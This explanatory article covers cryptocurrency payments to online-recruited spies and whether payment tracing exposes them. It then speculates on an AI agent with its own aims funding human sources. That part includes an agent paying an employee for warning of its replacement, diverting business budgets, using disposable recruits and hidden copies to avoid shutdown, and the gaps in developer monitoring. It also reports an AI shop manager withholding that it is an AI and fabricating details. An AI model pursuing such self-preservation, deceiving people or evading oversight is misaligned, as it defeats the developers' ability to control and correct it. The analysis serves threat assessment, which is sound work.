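FBI officers posing as foreign buyers paid Jonathan Toebbe and Jareh Dalke in cryptocurrency. Foreign intelligence services also use it, often to send small sums to people they recruited online and may never meet. The payments leave a public record, but in cases where the cause of the arrest is known, that record has mostly helped investigators after the arrest.

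### What the ledger records

Cryptocurrency is digital money that people can send to one another without a bank. Bitcoin payments move between addresses, which are strings of letters and numbers that work much like account numbers. Whoever holds an address's secret key can spend the money there. A wallet is the app or device that stores the keys.

The blockchain is a public ledger of every bitcoin payment, and thousands of computers hold copies of it. Each entry gives the addresses, the amount and the time, but no names. Banks know their customers' names, but outsiders cannot browse their records. If the KGB had paid Aldrich Ames in bitcoin, investigators who knew his addresses could have read the payments without waiting for his bank's records.

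Blockchain tracing means following payments through the ledger until they reach an address that investigators can tie to a person. One method is to group addresses that probably have the same owner. Suppose a single payment draws two bitcoins from address A and three from address B. The sender needed the keys to both, so the same person or company probably controls both. If B later pays jointly with C, then C joins the group, and identifying the owner of any one address probably identifies the owner of all three. The inference can fail because some businesses pool their customers' money.

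Exchanges, which swap cryptocurrency for ordinary money, can often tell investigators who owns an account that received a payment, because many countries require them to check their customers' identity. But the name on the account may not be the real owner's. The US Department of Justice accused members of Project Lakhta, a Russian influence operation, of using real Americans' identities to open cryptocurrency accounts.

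A seized phone can be better evidence because it may contain both the wallet and the messages in which the handler set the task and promised the money. A recipient who cooperates can tell investigators which payments came from his handler.

All these methods need an address or a suspect to start from. People make hundreds of thousands of bitcoin payments a day, and nothing in the ledger shows which ones went to spies.

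### One page for $41,000

The largest bitcoin payments in the recent cases went to someone who was pretending to be a source. The US Department of Justice's *Two Chinese Intelligence Officers Charged with Obstruction of Justice* describes the 2022 charges against Guochun He and Zheng Wang. The two men allegedly believed they had recruited an employee of an American law enforcement agency and wanted the prosecution's plans in a case against a Chinese telecommunications company, which The Hindu names as Huawei.

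In October 2021 the employee, a double agent for the FBI, sent them one page of what looked like a secret strategy memo. The government had written it for the investigation. Guochun He allegedly replied that the page was exactly what he had been waiting for, and paid about $41,000 in bitcoin. A year later he sent about $20,000 more as a reward. The Hindu reports that the officers also allegedly handed over cash and jewellery, so the ledger shows only part of what they spent.

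The FBI did not have to trace the bitcoin to discover the scheme, because the person receiving it was working for the bureau. Prosecutors added two counts of money laundering against Guochun He because of the payments, and he faces up to 60 years in prison, compared with 20 for Wang. Neither man was in custody when the department announced the charges, which remain allegations.

### A teenager's $500

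Laken Pavan was a 17-year-old Canadian army reservist who supported Russia's war in Ukraine. Saito, Koper and colleagues (2025) reconstructed his case from more than 1,400 pages of Polish court documents in the Reuters investigation *The Bitcoin trail revealing how Russia pressured a teen to spy*. In April 2024 he travelled to Russian-occupied Donetsk, where officers of the FSB, Russia's main security agency, detained him. He later told prosecutors that they had threatened to kill him if he refused to work for them and promised him citizenship and an apartment if he agreed.

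The FSB gave him $2,000 in cash and sent him to Europe to take photographs. When he ran short of money in Copenhagen, he pestered his handler, whom he knew only as Slon ("elephant"), until two bitcoin payments arrived on 20 and 21 May. Together they were worth just over $500. Soon afterwards, drunk and frightened in a Warsaw hotel, he asked the receptionist to call the police and confessed. A Polish court sentenced him to 20 months.

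The court file listed the wallet addresses. At Reuters' request, two tracing companies, Global Ledger and Recoveris, worked backwards from them:

1. Two wallets that Pavan identified as Slon's had paid him.
2. Each had first received a similar amount from an intermediary. This fits Pavan's testimony that Slon kept saying he had to top up his own account.
3. The intermediaries had received hundreds of thousands of dollars' worth of bitcoin from one large wallet, opened in June 2022.

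The large wallet had handled more than $600 million in three years. It had also sent bitcoin to Garantex, an exchange under American and European sanctions. Recoveris noticed that money left this group of wallets during Moscow business hours.

None of this identifies the large wallet's owner. Pavan's pay was about a millionth of what passed through it, so nearly all the rest could have been unrelated to spying. The business hours are also weak evidence, since Istanbul is in the same time zone as Moscow. Ago Ambur, a former head of Estonia's cybercrime bureau, compared this kind of pattern to a knife at a crime scene, which without fingerprints "remains just a clue". The link between Slon's wallets and Pavan is much stronger, because it rests on messages and testimony as well as the ledger.

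Tracing also missed most of Pavan's pay, since about four-fifths of it was cash.

### Recruits for Iran

Iran has recruited people in Israel on a larger scale. *Jewish American charged in Israel with spying for Iran* (Yosef and Liebermann) describes Eli Lavon, a 21-year-old American seminary student whom Israel charged in July 2026. According to the indictment, he answered a job advertisement on Telegram, and an Iranian agent then had him film an abandoned building and the inside of a grocery shop. The agent also told him to hide a cigarette packet in a shopping centre's bathroom, with a note inside reading "The job is complete".

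Lavon eventually blocked this agent but allegedly then worked for a second. The two paid him a total of about $1,379 in cryptocurrency, roughly what James Fondren got for a single paper. Lavon faces 14 counts of passing information to the enemy. His lawyer says the indictment does not match reality.

Israel has charged others over similar sums. JNS's *IDF soldier charged over contact with Iranians* reports that Or Beilin allegedly received about $9,000 in cryptocurrency. The Jerusalem Post's *Ashkelon couple indicted for allegedly conducting espionage for Iran* reports another cryptocurrency case from August 2026, in which one suspect faces 16 counts of passing information.

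Shin Bet, Israel's domestic security service, reported that prosecutors indicted 25 people in 2025 for spying for Iran and that the authorities thwarted 120 incidents. According to The Jerusalem Post, the service also counted 400% more Iranian plots to use Israelis in 2025 than in 2024, after a 400% rise in 2024. Taken literally, those figures mean there were 25 times as many plots in 2025 as in 2023. Some of the rise may be due to the authorities searching more closely, and 2023 was a low starting point.

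The totals vary between accounts. An article in The Jerusalem Post on research by the Dor Moriah Analytical Center gives about 25 people but more than 35 indictments for the same year. The two figures may cover different periods, or some people may have faced more than one indictment. Yosef and Liebermann put the number of Israelis indicted since 2023 at 60 or more.

Shin Bet says most of the Jewish Israelis in these cases spied for money, but it is less clear how many knew whom they were working for. New Lines Magazine's *Dozens of Israelis Were Recruited via Telegram to Spy for Iran*, drawing on reporting by Haaretz, describes most of an earlier group of detainees as "clueless" people who thought they had found ordinary jobs, though detainees have an obvious reason to plead ignorance. A man named Stern ran errands for a Telegram contact called "Anna" and was paid in cryptocurrency. Hidabroot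 reports that the court found he had suspected a foreign handler early on and ignored the suspicion.

### Recruited on Telegram, paid in cash

Handlers who recruit through an app may still pay in cash. The US Department of Justice's *Russian National Indicted for Acting as a Foreign Agent of Russia* (2026) announced charges in November against Igor D'iu, whom handlers had allegedly recruited on Telegram to watch employees of a Silicon Valley defence company. In *Russian charged with spying on Palantir employees for Moscow*, Martin (2026) reports that D'iu collected three cash payments of $15,000 from couriers.

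He came to police attention when he followed an employee's car for nearly 30 miles, running a red light as she tried to get away, and she called 911. Police found his rented car, and he told them he had wanted to ask her on a date. Investigators later found $18,035 in cash at his home and, in accounts under his own name, internet searches for the company and its employees' home addresses.

intelNews' *US indicts members of Russian spy cell for plotting assassinations* (2026) summarises a second American case, the September indictment of members of an alleged Russian network that tried to hire people to watch and kill exiles. The network promised a Venezuelan in the New York area between $1,000 and $1,500 for surveillance, and paid an American in Lithuania $200. intelNews does not report how the network sent money, so neither man should be counted as a cryptocurrency case.

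### Did the payment trail lead to the arrest?

| Case | Payment | What exposed it | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guochun He and Zheng Wang, for China | About $61,000 in bitcoin, plus cash and jewellery | Their supposed source worked for the FBI | Charged |
| Laken Pavan, for Russia | Over $500 in bitcoin and $2,000 in cash | He confessed | Convicted |
| Igor D'iu, for Russia | $45,000 in cash | The woman he followed called the police | Charged |
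| Eli Lavon, for Iran | About $1,379 in cryptocurrency | Unclear | Charged |

The payment trail was not the first lead in any of the three cases where the first lead is known. Global Ledger's *Crypto clues in the teen spy case beyond the Reuters story* also places Pavan's arrest before the tracing. This is fairly good evidence, since Global Ledger sells tracing and would gain more from the opposite story.

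But three cases are very few, and D'iu's doesn't count as a test because his pay was never recorded on the ledger. Even if payment trails started half of all cryptocurrency cases, there would be a one-in-four chance that the other two both started some other way. It is also unclear what started the cases against Lavon and the other Israeli suspects. A security service that found a spy through his wallet might well prefer not to disclose it.

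Investigators can trace a payment to an unknown suspect if they make the payment themselves. In January 2023 an undercover officer paid $250 in bitcoin for stolen data offered by a hacker called IntelBroker. According to The Block's *FBI's undercover $250 Bitcoin payment helps take down alleged serial corporate hacker*, the FBI's complaint presents that payment as pivotal in tracking down the suspect. The case involved no foreign service, but the method would work on a spy who sold to an undercover officer. It would not find a spy who already had a real buyer, because investigators would not know which address received the payment.

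Payments can also help connect a suspect with an operation already under investigation. SecuriTricks' *Affidavit in Support of Application for Criminal Complaint* (2026), a summary of an FBI affidavit, describes cryptocurrency transactions as part of the link between Denis Obrezko, a Russian, and a hacking group for which he allegedly obtained a server. He is an alleged accomplice rather than a paid source.

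### What low-paid recruits deliver

Most recruits found online seem to deliver little. New Lines Magazine reports that none of the detainees in the group it describes had access to classified information, and nearly all earned a few hundred dollars at most. One of them bought a packet of cigarettes and photographed it. The court documents in Pavan's case contain no sign that he obtained anything sensitive.

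An errand such as photographing a cigarette packet may test whether a recruit follows instructions before the handler asks for more. Some recruits then refuse to go further. Lavon refused to give the second agent the names of his fellow students. The two men in the American indictment apparently turned down $40,000 and $25,000 to commit murder, though both had agreed to surveillance. The US Department of Justice's *United States of America v. Yuri Khrameev* (2026) says that the network recruited the first man "to carry out the assassination", but this may describe what the network wanted rather than what he accepted.

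A few alleged recruits were more dangerous. Prosecutors accuse Raz Cohen, a reservist in Israel's Iron Dome air defence system, of passing on secret information for about $1,000 in cryptocurrency, according to All Israel News' *Israeli Iron Dome soldier charged with spying for Iran*. Ynetnews' *Spies among us* describes the charges against Asher Binyamin Weiss, who allegedly watched a nuclear scientist so that Iranian agents could arrange a killing. Cohen was allegedly paid less than Lavon, so a small fee doesn't guarantee that what the buyer got was harmless.

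Even dull footage may have been useful to Iran. Yosef and Liebermann report that Iranian missiles later targeted several sites that recruits had allegedly filmed. But Iran may have picked those targets before it asked for the footage, and many would have been easy to find on a map.

Nobody knows what share of these recruits get caught, because Shin Bet can count the incidents it thwarted but not those it missed. The known cases also make recruits look less capable than they are, because a careless beginner is easier to find than a careful official with real access.

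### Why a service accepts the failures

European governments expelled many Russian diplomats and intelligence officers after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, and a senior NATO official told Reuters that Moscow turned to criminals and novices to fill the gap. Saito and colleagues counted at least 12 teenagers arrested in Russia-linked cases in Germany, Poland, Britain and Lithuania, as well as dozens in Ukraine. Russia accuses Ukraine of recruiting young people in the same way, mainly for arson.

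Cheap recruits also make financial sense, even if few of them succeed. If each recruit costs $1,000 and one in 50 delivers something useful (both numbers are invented), a useful result costs $50,000 on average, about what the KGB paid Ames for his first delivery. The result is probably worth far less than what Ames supplied, but the service risks no trained officer to get it. The recruit bears almost all of the danger. In Israel, he can go to prison for up to 15 years, a penalty that a government campaign called "Easy Money, Hefty Price" now advertises.

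The FBI calls such people "disposable agents", according to Martin. They can't betray much, since they rarely know who is directing them. A service that wants to spread alarm may benefit even from an arrest, because the public learns from the news that foreign agents are at work nearby.

Losing a recruit still puts the handler at risk. Pavan did not know Slon's real name, but he gave Polish investigators more than 300 messages and the addresses of the wallets that had paid him. If Slon used the same wallets to pay anyone else, those payments are in the ledger too.

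## Whether an AI could keep paid human sources

Eli Lavon, whom Israel charged with passing information to Iran, allegedly took orders and cryptocurrency from strangers on Telegram. Software could have sent those orders and payments. An AI agent is an AI system that can carry out a series of actions, such as browsing websites, sending messages and making payments, with little supervision. If an agent began to pursue aims that its developers did not intend, it might obtain money, keep it in cryptocurrency, and pay people for errands or information. For example, it could buy photographs of a data centre, or pay an employee for advance warning that the developer planned to replace the agent.

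Researchers at METR, an independent organisation that tests AI systems, found that such an agent could earn significant sums from existing kinds of scam and obtain computing power, according to PulseAugur's *METR researchers warn rogue AI agents could multiply and acquire resources*, an automated summary of their analysis. They thought the authorities would probably find it impractical to shut down hidden copies. Even so, METR gave a specific test for this threat a lower priority than tests of general autonomy and adaptability.

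Independent researchers Mehta and Deshkumar (2026) are more worried about the hiring. In *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, they argue that people who assess AI should ask what an agent can pay a human to do, as well as what it can do itself. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) treats loss of control over AI as a serious possibility, but judges that current systems are unlikely to copy themselves successfully across the internet in real conditions.

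These arguments are about self-supporting AI and one-off errands. Keeping a source for years is harder, and an AI could be good at one part of it and bad at another.

### Getting the money

The best-known trials come from Andon Labs, a start-up that puts AI agents in charge of real businesses. In 2025 it worked with Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, on a small shop in Anthropic's lunchroom. An agent called Claudius chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers. At first it lost money, partly because staff talked it into selling tungsten cubes at a loss. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase, in which newer models, better records and a compulsory price check largely ended the loss-making weeks. Claudius still could not pay for anything itself, so it needed a person for every purchase.

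Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine*, recounts that the experiment grew into AI-run shops and cafés within about a year of the first vending machine. Andon Labs gave Luna, a Claude agent, $100,000, a corporate card and a San Francisco shop called Andon Market, according to The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human*. InternetUA's *Штучний інтелект вперше звільнив людину* (2026), a Ukrainian article based on Time's reporting, reports the shop's losses. Another agent, Mona, runs a café in Stockholm, according to Landymore (2026) in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*.

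| Trial | Model | Budget | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office shops, second phase | Claude Sonnet 4.0, then 4.5 | – | Loss-making weeks largely ended |
| Andon Market | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | $100,000 | Lost almost $40,000 in five months |
| Stockholm café | Google Gemini | $21,000 | Sold $5,700 and spent over $16,000 in about a month |

These trials are a poor guide to what an AI could earn in secret. New shops often lose money at first, and Andon Labs never expected Andon Market to make a profit. An agent that wanted money for something else would more likely choose work it could do entirely online, with no lease or stock to pay for, than open a shop.

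AISI's RepliBench tests are closer to the scenario. They measure the skills an AI would need to copy itself and keep running. The tasks include passing the identity checks that financial companies require and buying computing time from a cloud provider. On 11 of the 20 evaluations, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, while two models succeeded more than 60% of the time by summer 2025. The leading models did best at obtaining money and computing power, but struggled to copy themselves onto new machines and stay there.

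The tasks are simpler than their real-world equivalents, and an AI acting in the real world would have to complete several in a row without anyone noticing. If it had a 60% chance of succeeding at each of five steps, it would complete all five only about 8% of the time. But these results end in the third quarter of 2025, so today's models probably do better.

An AI agent may not need to earn money to pay sources if somebody has already entrusted it with some. One per cent of Luna's budget was $1,000, about what Raz Cohen allegedly received for information on Israel's Iron Dome. The whole budget was at least twice what James Fondren was paid for eleven years of papers. If nobody checked the accounts, an AI could divert enough money from a business to pay cheap sources long before it could run the business at a profit.

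### Holding and sending it

Companies already offer AI agents ways to hold and spend money. In November 2026 Visa launched an experimental wallet that lets an agent do creative tasks online to earn stablecoins, a type of cryptocurrency designed to keep a steady value. Faisal (2026) explains in *Visa Launches an Agent Wallet That Lets AI Agents Earn Stablecoins* that a US cardholder first confirms the card with a one-time code from the bank. Visa then lists the agent's public key in a directory, which businesses can use to check that a request came from that agent.

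AISI also examined more than 1,000 publicly listed tools that connect AI systems to financial services. Between December 2024 and July 2025, a growing share of the new tools let an AI move assets or trade rather than only read data. AISI did not check whether each tool worked as its publisher claimed.

Daodu (2026) reports in *AI Agents Can Already Pay in Crypto* that Amazon and JPMorgan block AI agents that make payments. This makes ordinary shopping harder for an agent, but it could still pay a person who accepts cryptocurrency directly, without using either company.

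Holding cryptocurrency is probably the easiest part of the scenario, because software can store a wallet's secret key as well as a person can. But anyone who controls the computers the agent runs on may be able to copy the key and take the money. If the agent runs on its developer's machines, that includes the developer, who is its opponent in this scenario.

### Hiring people

Luna advertised jobs on the website Indeed, interviewed applicants by phone and offered some of them work after a single call of five to 15 minutes. Mona advertised on LinkedIn. Both did this with permission and under supervision. Andon Labs legally employs the staff at Andon Market and guarantees their pay.

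In August 2026, *Claude Was Put in Charge of Human Workers—and Fired One* (Perrigo, 2026) reported that Luna had dismissed an employee for the first time. The employee had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. The Next Web adds that Luna had written an attendance policy and then lost track of it. Andon Labs had to tell Luna to search its records before it recommended the dismissal, and people at the lab reviewed the recommendation and carried it out. Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of the lab, thought a human boss would probably have acted much sooner.

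AI agents can also hire strangers for single tasks. RentAHuman, a marketplace launched in February 2026, lets them post jobs through software and holds their payment in escrow until the work is done. The site advertises more than 787,000 profiles and suggests tasks such as inspecting a shopfront, collecting a package or documenting an event. Iran's recruits in Israel did much the same work. The number of profiles overstates the workforce, though. In *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (JURIST, 2026), a lawyer describes signing up mostly out of curiosity.

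Mehta and Deshkumar collected all 303 tasks visible on the site on 20 February 2026. Of these, 99 (33%) came through software channels, and people or programs had posted the rest through the ordinary web page. One account posted 20 tasks with a median gap of 28 seconds. That looks automated, but a person may have told the software what to post.

The researchers each judged separately whether a task posed a security risk. The risky ones included account fraud, impersonation and the buying of followers on social media. Twelve involved observing or checking something, which is the closest to spying:

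- An account named "Claude" offered $10 for photographs of a glacier with location data attached.
- An automated system posted seven tasks that asked people to phone a public library and send their answers to a computer.
- Another task asked someone to find a named person in San Francisco and make contact face to face.

The glacier task involved no secret information, and none of these tasks proves that an AI was pursuing an aim of its own. Mehta and Deshkumar saw hints of agents acting beyond their instructions, such as seven jobs posted by an account apparently linked to a coding assistant, but they could not rule out that a person was behind the account. They clearly found people using automation to commission fraud.

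The tasks drew almost 30,000 applications, but workers filled few of the 12,049 places on offer. One table in the study gives the share as 0.8%, but the text reports 295 filled places, which would be 2.4%. One of the researchers followed an Instagram page as a task required and sent proof, but was never accepted or paid. In Ars Technica's *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman* (2026), the reporter also earned nothing. This was the site's first month, and it may work better now, but finding willing people was clearly easier than completing a deal with them.

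### How an AI compares with a human service

| | Human intelligence service | AI with its own money |
|---|---|---|
| Steady funds | A state budget that can last for decades | What it can earn or divert until someone stops it |
| Judging reports | Trained officers and other sources, but officers also believe what suits them | Quick comparison of many reports, but recent agents were easy to fool |
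| Many sources at once | Each officer can look after only a few | A very large number, if its records are good |
| Personal trust | Meetings, favours and shared danger | Messages and calls, though some people do grow attached to AI |
| Protection if caught | Escape plans, resettlement, help for the family | Perhaps money for a lawyer |
| Recourse if cheated | No court, but officials and a reputation to appeal to | No court and nobody to appeal to |
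| Telling a source from the police | Surveillance, background checks and colleagues, with frequent mistakes | Mostly online checks, but no officer to arrest |

A source cares how long the payments will last as well as how large they are. If he thinks there is a 20% chance each month that someone will shut the AI down or freeze its money, then by the rule for bought loyalty he can expect five more months on average. He would be foolish to accept a retirement fund on those terms. The AI has one advantage over the KGB, which is that a source can check a cryptocurrency wallet on the public ledger, whereas Robert Hanssen could not check his balance in Moscow. But unless a third party held the money, the AI could empty the wallet the day before payday.

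Claudius's record of judging reports is discouraging. When a member of staff claimed to have seen people taking things from the fridge without paying, Claudius didn't check the story. It asked the informant to become its security officer and began to negotiate a wage, offering $10 an hour, well below California's minimum. Someone also persuaded it, without any evidence, that a whole department had voted for a particular name for its new manager. Anthropic suspects that many of these mistakes came from training the models to be helpful.

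The new manager was a second AI, Seymour Cash, whose job included stopping Claudius from being too generous. It approved about eight requests for lenient treatment for every one it refused. The two agents ran on the same model and had many of the same blind spots. An AI that asks a copy of itself to check a source's report may therefore get little more than a repeat of its own opinion.

An AI could get more reliable answers by asking several people the same question. Suppose each worker fakes his answer a fifth of the time, and all the fakers give the same wrong answer. A single worker is then right 80% of the time, the majority of three workers 90%, and the majority of five 94%. At $25 each, five workers cost $125. The workers must be different people, because one person with five accounts could sell the same made-up answer five times. In the fabrication model, a worker who expects only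 one job also has no future income to lose by lying. The method works only for things that many people can see, not for secrets known to only a few.

Software can hold far more conversations at once than a handler can, but it also has to remember them. Mona ordered 6,000 napkins and 3,000 rubber gloves for a café with a handful of staff. An Andon Labs employee blamed its limited context window, the amount of text a model can take into account at one time. Older orders dropped out of the window, and Mona ordered again. An AI that forgot a source's danger signal this way could get the source arrested. Better record-keeping may fix this weakness, since it was among the changes that helped Claudius.

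Some people could feel loyal to software. In AISI's survey of 2,028 people in the UK, 33% had used AI for emotional support or company in the previous year, and 4% did so daily. When one companion service broke down, posts on a forum for its users rose in one spike to more than 30 times the usual hourly number, and many described symptoms of withdrawal. AISI also found that larger models were more persuasive. So an AI could probably become important to a lonely source, but the survey didn't measure whether he would risk prison for it.

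**Protection and recourse.** MI6 got Oleg Gordievsky out of Moscow, and the CIA supported Oleg Penkovsky's family, though no court could have forced it to. Both services had the staff and passports to help sources, and future recruits to reassure. An AI could promise a source the same treatment, but it has no country to take him to. Escrow would give him some protection on a lawful job but much less on an unlawful one, because he can't easily complain to the escrow site that a buyer refused to pay for stolen documents.

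An AI would struggle to spot an undercover officer posing as a source. Human intelligence officers have had the same problem, and some allegedly paid an FBI double agent about $61,000 in bitcoin. An AI could survive more of these mistakes than a person could, because the police can't imprison it. But every false source would collect its messages and wallet addresses, and enough of these might lead investigators to the computers it runs on.

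### Whether the source knows

Most sources would probably not know that an AI was paying them. On RentAHuman, 300 of the 303 tasks were labeled as posted by a human, including all 99 that came through software channels. Luna, an AI, sometimes told job applicants what it was only if they asked. Its stated reason was that saying so at the start "would confuse candidates and likely deter good applicants".

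A source who thinks he is working for a company, a journalist or a foreign government can have any of the usual motives. The AI would in effect be running a false-flag operation, and it would have to keep its story consistent for as long as it used the source. Recent AI agents slip up easily. During a job interview, Luna said that its shop sold tea, which it doesn't. Moneywise quotes the email Luna sent minutes later, admitting to "fabricating plausible-sounding details under conversational pressure". Job applicants may forgive that, but a frightened source would start to wonder who he was dealing with.

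A source might also ask to meet his handler. An AI could hire someone to play that role. One poster on RentAHuman offered $60 an hour for someone to speak on another person's behalf in job interviews and daily meetings. Like other middlemen, the stand-in would learn who the source was, could keep part of his pay, and could sell his identity to the police.

A source who knows they are working for an AI is likely to want cash quickly. One employee of Andon Market called working for an AI nauseating but said he needed the job, according to InternetUA. Need may be enough to make someone accept shop work with guaranteed wages from a real company, and it might be enough for a small errand. It is harder to imagine Adolf Tolkachev working for an AI, because he wanted the United States to recognise the value of his work. A few people might help an AI out of sympathy, but nobody has measured how many.

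A source who knows that his buyer is an AI could also blackmail it. He could threaten to tell the developer, which might be able to switch the AI off the same day. No KGB source had that power over the KGB. The AI's obvious response is to pay him more, but he could then repeat the threat to get another payment.

His legal position would also be unusual. If he knew that the buyer was an AI acting alone, he could argue that he did not intend to help another nation. Prosecutors could still point to harm to the United States, and he might have broken other laws.

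### What small payments could buy

Mehta and Deshkumar's tasks give a rough idea of prices. These are what posters offered, and many workers probably received nothing.

| Task | Pay offered |
|---|---|
| Register with a cryptocurrency exchange and pass its identity check | $3–5 |
| Photograph a place, with location data attached | $10 |
| Open email and phone accounts | $12–15 |
| Open a verified account on a financial platform | $150 |

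The median price across all 303 tasks was $25. (The study's abstract applies this figure to the abusive tasks, but most kinds of abuse were cheaper.) An AI could plausibly buy any of these things from a stranger it never contacted again. The worker needs no special access and may not suspect that he is doing anything wrong. The job takes about an hour, and the buyer can often check the result immediately.

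The identity checks matter most for the rest of the scenario. An AI has no passport, but it can pay someone who has one a few dollars to open an account. Hired people could therefore remove an obstacle to the AI getting more money.

Other kinds of information require a long-term source. An employee has to keep his job to report on what his company plans next month, and he will want to know that his buyer can protect him. A source may also gain access later, as Fondren did when he returned to government work. A buyer who had hired him for one task in 1997 would have missed that access.

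### Would an AI need long-term sources at all?

A sceptic can object that an AI has no reason to copy the human practice of keeping paid sources. It might break into a company's computers and read the plans itself. If it needed a person to do something physical, it could hire a new stranger for each job, as Russia and Iran already do with cheap recruits. A long relationship gives a source time to grow greedy, get caught or change his mind.

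The objection seems right for most purposes. Organisations keep most of their secrets on computers, and software can search a stolen archive faster than a handler can question a source. Keeping a human source in place for years makes sense only when the information can't be reached over a network, when it exists only in conversation, or when the AI needs someone to act inside a building that strangers can't enter.

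Constant hiring, however, makes it more likely that someone will report the recruiter. If each new recruit has a 1 in 50 chance of going to the police, there is a 64% chance that at least one of 50 recruits will do so. Russia can tolerate that risk because losing a recruit like Laken Pavan does little harm to the FSB. An AI on its developer's computers might not survive the first serious report, so it would have good reason to rely on a few people it had already tested.

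An AI that had copied itself onto hidden machines would be in a position more like Russia's and could treat recruits as disposable. It could promise loyal sources a future but would have less need of them. An AI without such copies would need loyal sources most and be least able to promise them a future. Copying themselves and staying in place were the hardest steps for models in AISI's tests. Long-term sources would probably be rare in either case.

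### Where someone could notice or stop it

Developers can watch an agent most closely while it runs on their own computers. They can record what it does, withhold payment tools, or require a person's approval, as Anthropic did with Claudius. A developer that required approval only for large sums would let a $25 errand through. Automatic monitoring can cover small payments too, though its results are mixed. AISI searched more than 2,700 records of past tests for signs that models were deliberately underperforming and found none. But its detection methods were less accurate on a larger model with a harder task.

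A developer loses this control once it publishes a model for anyone to download, because users can cheaply remove the safeguards and turn off the monitoring. In 2025, AISI estimated that the best downloadable models were four to eight months behind the leading closed ones. The loss of control matters less for an AI that develops its own aims than for a criminal or foreign service that deliberately sets one up to recruit people. Such deliberate use may well happen first.

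Exchanges and payment companies can require proof of who is behind an agent. Visa's scheme ties each agent to a cardholder, so investigators would have someone to question. But the scheme can't show what the agent will do with the money, and an agent with something to hide would stay out of its directory. Some people will also pass an exchange's identity check on a stranger's behalf for $5. Investigators can still trace payments the AI makes through a public ledger, once they have an address to start from.

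Marketplaces could screen the tasks. Mehta and Deshkumar wrote seven simple rules to catch signs of abuse, such as requests to open accounts or move the conversation to Telegram. The rules flagged 52 of the 303 tasks, and only one of those was harmless. They would probably do worse on new tasks, because the researchers wrote them after labelling these 303. The count of correct hits is also doubtful, since the study reports 51 but sorts at most 35 tasks into its kinds of abuse.

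Something so rare would be hard to find even with a good filter. The rules wrongly flagged one of about 250 harmless tasks. If one task in 10,000 came from an AI with aims of its own, that error rate would produce about 40 false alarms for each real case, even if the rules caught every real one. They might well miss some, since a request to photograph a building looks the same whoever sends it. Mehta and Deshkumar also want sites to reveal when an agent posted a task. That would help workers, but a program that uses the ordinary web page would still pass for a person.

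A business that gives an AI agent a budget can compare the agent's payments with what the business received, and an unexplained series of small transfers to strangers ought to stand out. A source's employer can monitor who opens and prints its secrets, which is how the FBI identified Jareh Dalke from the NSA's records. Looking for sudden wealth, such as the house Aldrich Ames bought, would help less because an extra $25 wouldn't visibly change how a source lives.

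Police can get messages and payment addresses by posing as willing workers or by questioning recruits who lose their nerve. They may still draw the wrong conclusion, because a recruit who has seen only a screen name can't tell them whether a person was behind it, and detectives will suspect a foreign service or a fraudster first. If they trace the agent to a company's servers, they can ask the company to stop it, but if they trace it to rented machines in several countries, they have nobody to arrest, and METR's researchers doubted that the authorities could shut down every copy.
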